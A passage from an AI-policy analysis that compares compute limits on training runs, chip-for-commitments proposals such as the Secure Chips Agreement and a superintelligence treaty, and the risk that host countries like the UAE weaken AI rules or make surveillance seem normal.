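Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, fears that national AI programmes will reduce cooperation even if no country means to sabotage it, because each government treats foreign technology as a weakness, moves research into classified laboratories and gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The steady support for rules on autonomous weapons is mild evidence against this, although governments may vote for such rules at the United Nations and still hide their research.

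The effect of a single country staying out depends on how low the limit is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which they think could cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

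The table uses the speeds from earlier examples to show how quickly two national clusters could reach different limits.

| Limit on one training run | 750 H100s | Abu Dhabi's government cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Almost 11 years | About 500 days |
| 10^25 operations | About 13 months | About 50 days |
| 10^24 operations | About 39 days | About 5 days |

South Korea's national model took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, so the proposed ban would have stopped it. Dozens of countries could exceed a limit this low, and one that refused to join might endanger the agreement. If the limit were 10^26 operations, very few national programmes would be large enough to matter yet. But each time better algorithms forced regulators to lower the limit, more countries would be able to exceed it.

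Refusal by the United States would matter far more than refusal by any of the hosts. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has about 1,200 times as much AI compute as Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Washington and Beijing are far from agreeing on a joint limit on training. They discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

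### When surveillance becomes ordinary

The claim that repressive uses of AI become normal is the hardest to test, because governments rarely explain whom they are copying. The trade in facial recognition shows that the tools spread, but a government that buys Chinese cameras may have wanted to watch protesters long before it saw China do it.

Technical standards offer more specific evidence. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many poorer countries adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a standard written around police surveillance could make such surveillance look routine in a modern city. Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring suggests that protective rules also spread, even to countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, though Kazakh officials may not follow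 the ban.

Democracies can also make repression seem acceptable by what they leave out of their agreements. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls them "aligned partners" and refers to the prosperity and independence of their peoples, but contains no commitment on surveillance or courts. An Emirati official could fairly tell critics that the world's leading AI power, along with Britain and Japan, considers the UAE a trusted partner as it is.

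### Chips in return for commitments

Several proposals would use access to chips or markets to persuade countries to accept common rules. In one of the earliest, from 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues called for an international body to certify countries, rather than individual companies, for how well they oversee civilian AI.

| Proposal | Condition | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Oversight of civilian AI meets international standards | Products made with AI can enter members' markets | Members refuse the products, and may refuse to supply chips |
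| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The country regulates frontier training to agreed standards and tracks its chips | It can import advanced chips in large numbers | Exporters withhold chips until the country complies |
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10^24 operations; monitoring of chips; limits on some research | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the forbidden project |
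| San Francisco Declaration | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Closer cooperation on AI and supply chains | None stated |

The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, is a useful precedent for certification and was one of Trager and colleagues' models. It put the UAE on its "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government had increased investigations and fines. The UAE is therefore willing to change how it enforces the law when a bad rating could lose it business. However, those changes were a much smaller concession than letting outsiders examine its intelligence services would be, and Trager and colleagues' plan covered only civilian AI.

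Belfield's proposed agreement would need the active cooperation of only a few chip-producing countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A new international agency would set safety standards and help check compliance. The exporters would start with a chip register, then add random audits and security features on the chips, and only as a last step refuse chips to countries outside the system.

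Some of Belfield's assumptions are out of date. In 2024 most assessments found that smuggling was insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate is far higher. Belfield also accepted that the plan would be less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and they have. More importantly, the United States has already given away much of the reward. Emirati ministries can buy advanced chips without a licence, so offering them access in return for new safety laws would give them little.

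Of the four proposals, only the superintelligence proposal would clearly cover small clusters. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so the 210 chips needed to search a country's phone calls would be subject to inspection. But inspectors would be looking for forbidden training and research, and a ministry could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, although they think the present course carries more.

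The San Francisco Declaration is the only one of the four that governments have signed, and also the vaguest. The signatories say they will set up working groups and cooperate on enforcement against theft and illicit transfers. Pax Silica's founding declaration of December 2025, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers more in return, promising to try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The pledge could help reduce leakage if members share information about smugglers, but it does not prohibit misuse at home or dangerous training by a member.

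### The inequality of the nuclear treaty

Belfield's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries may keep nuclear weapons and the rest promise not to acquire them. In return, the rest get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Critics of a similar deal for chips say it would again divide the world into countries trusted with a powerful technology and countries that have to earn it. Belfield thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent such limits.

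The nuclear example shows how long that resentment can last. The treaty's review conferences in 2015, 2022 and, most recently, May 2026 ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Yet very few countries have left the treaty or built a bomb, so a bargain can last even when many members consider it unfair.

Belfield replies that access to chips is a real benefit and that export controls already exist. Washington decides who gets chips under the current rules, whereas under an agreement an excluded country would know what it had to do to qualify. Chips are also useful to hospitals and companies as soon as they arrive, while many countries that joined the nuclear treaty never built a reactor. This is a good reply if the conditions are public and an international body applies them to exporters as well. Frazier's alternative would reduce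 the inequality further by making access the default. Countries would gain access to more advanced technology by accepting more transparency and reciprocal commitments, and a supplier would have to justify any refusal.

Exceptions for friendly countries would damage either version. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, agreed to trade with it anyway. India accepted inspections of its civilian reactors and kept its weapons. Other countries learned that a useful enough partner could get the trade benefits without joining the treaty. If the UAE can keep buying chips because of its alliance with the United States, countries such as Kazakhstan and Vietnam will reasonably ask why they should accept inspectors.

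### What weakening would look like

If a developer moved a training run to a lightly supervised country soon after a new safety law took effect, and electricity, chip supply and construction times had not changed, that would be evidence that the country was a haven from AI rules. It would be more convincing still if a developer preparing to sell shares told investors in its documents that it had chosen a country for its lighter AI rules, or if the host's investment agency advertised those rules. A rise in Gulf data centre capacity would prove little, because cheap power would produce the same rise.

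Researchers would need ministers or negotiators to name one country's refusal as a reason for staying out or leaving to show that it had discouraged others. So far, these officials have mostly named the great powers. The talks on autonomous weapons will provide a test by 2028. If Saudi Arabia or India blocks a binding text that the United States and Russia have accepted, the concern about host countries will look much stronger.

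Normalisation should be visible in what freer countries permit. Their governments might defend mass analysis of private messages by pointing to other countries that do it, or international standards might drop limits on facial recognition that were in earlier drafts. Another sign could come in April 2027, when G42's chip permission is due for renewal. If American officials again ask only about China, investment and security, other governments will have more reason to think that how a country treats its residents does not affect its access to chips.
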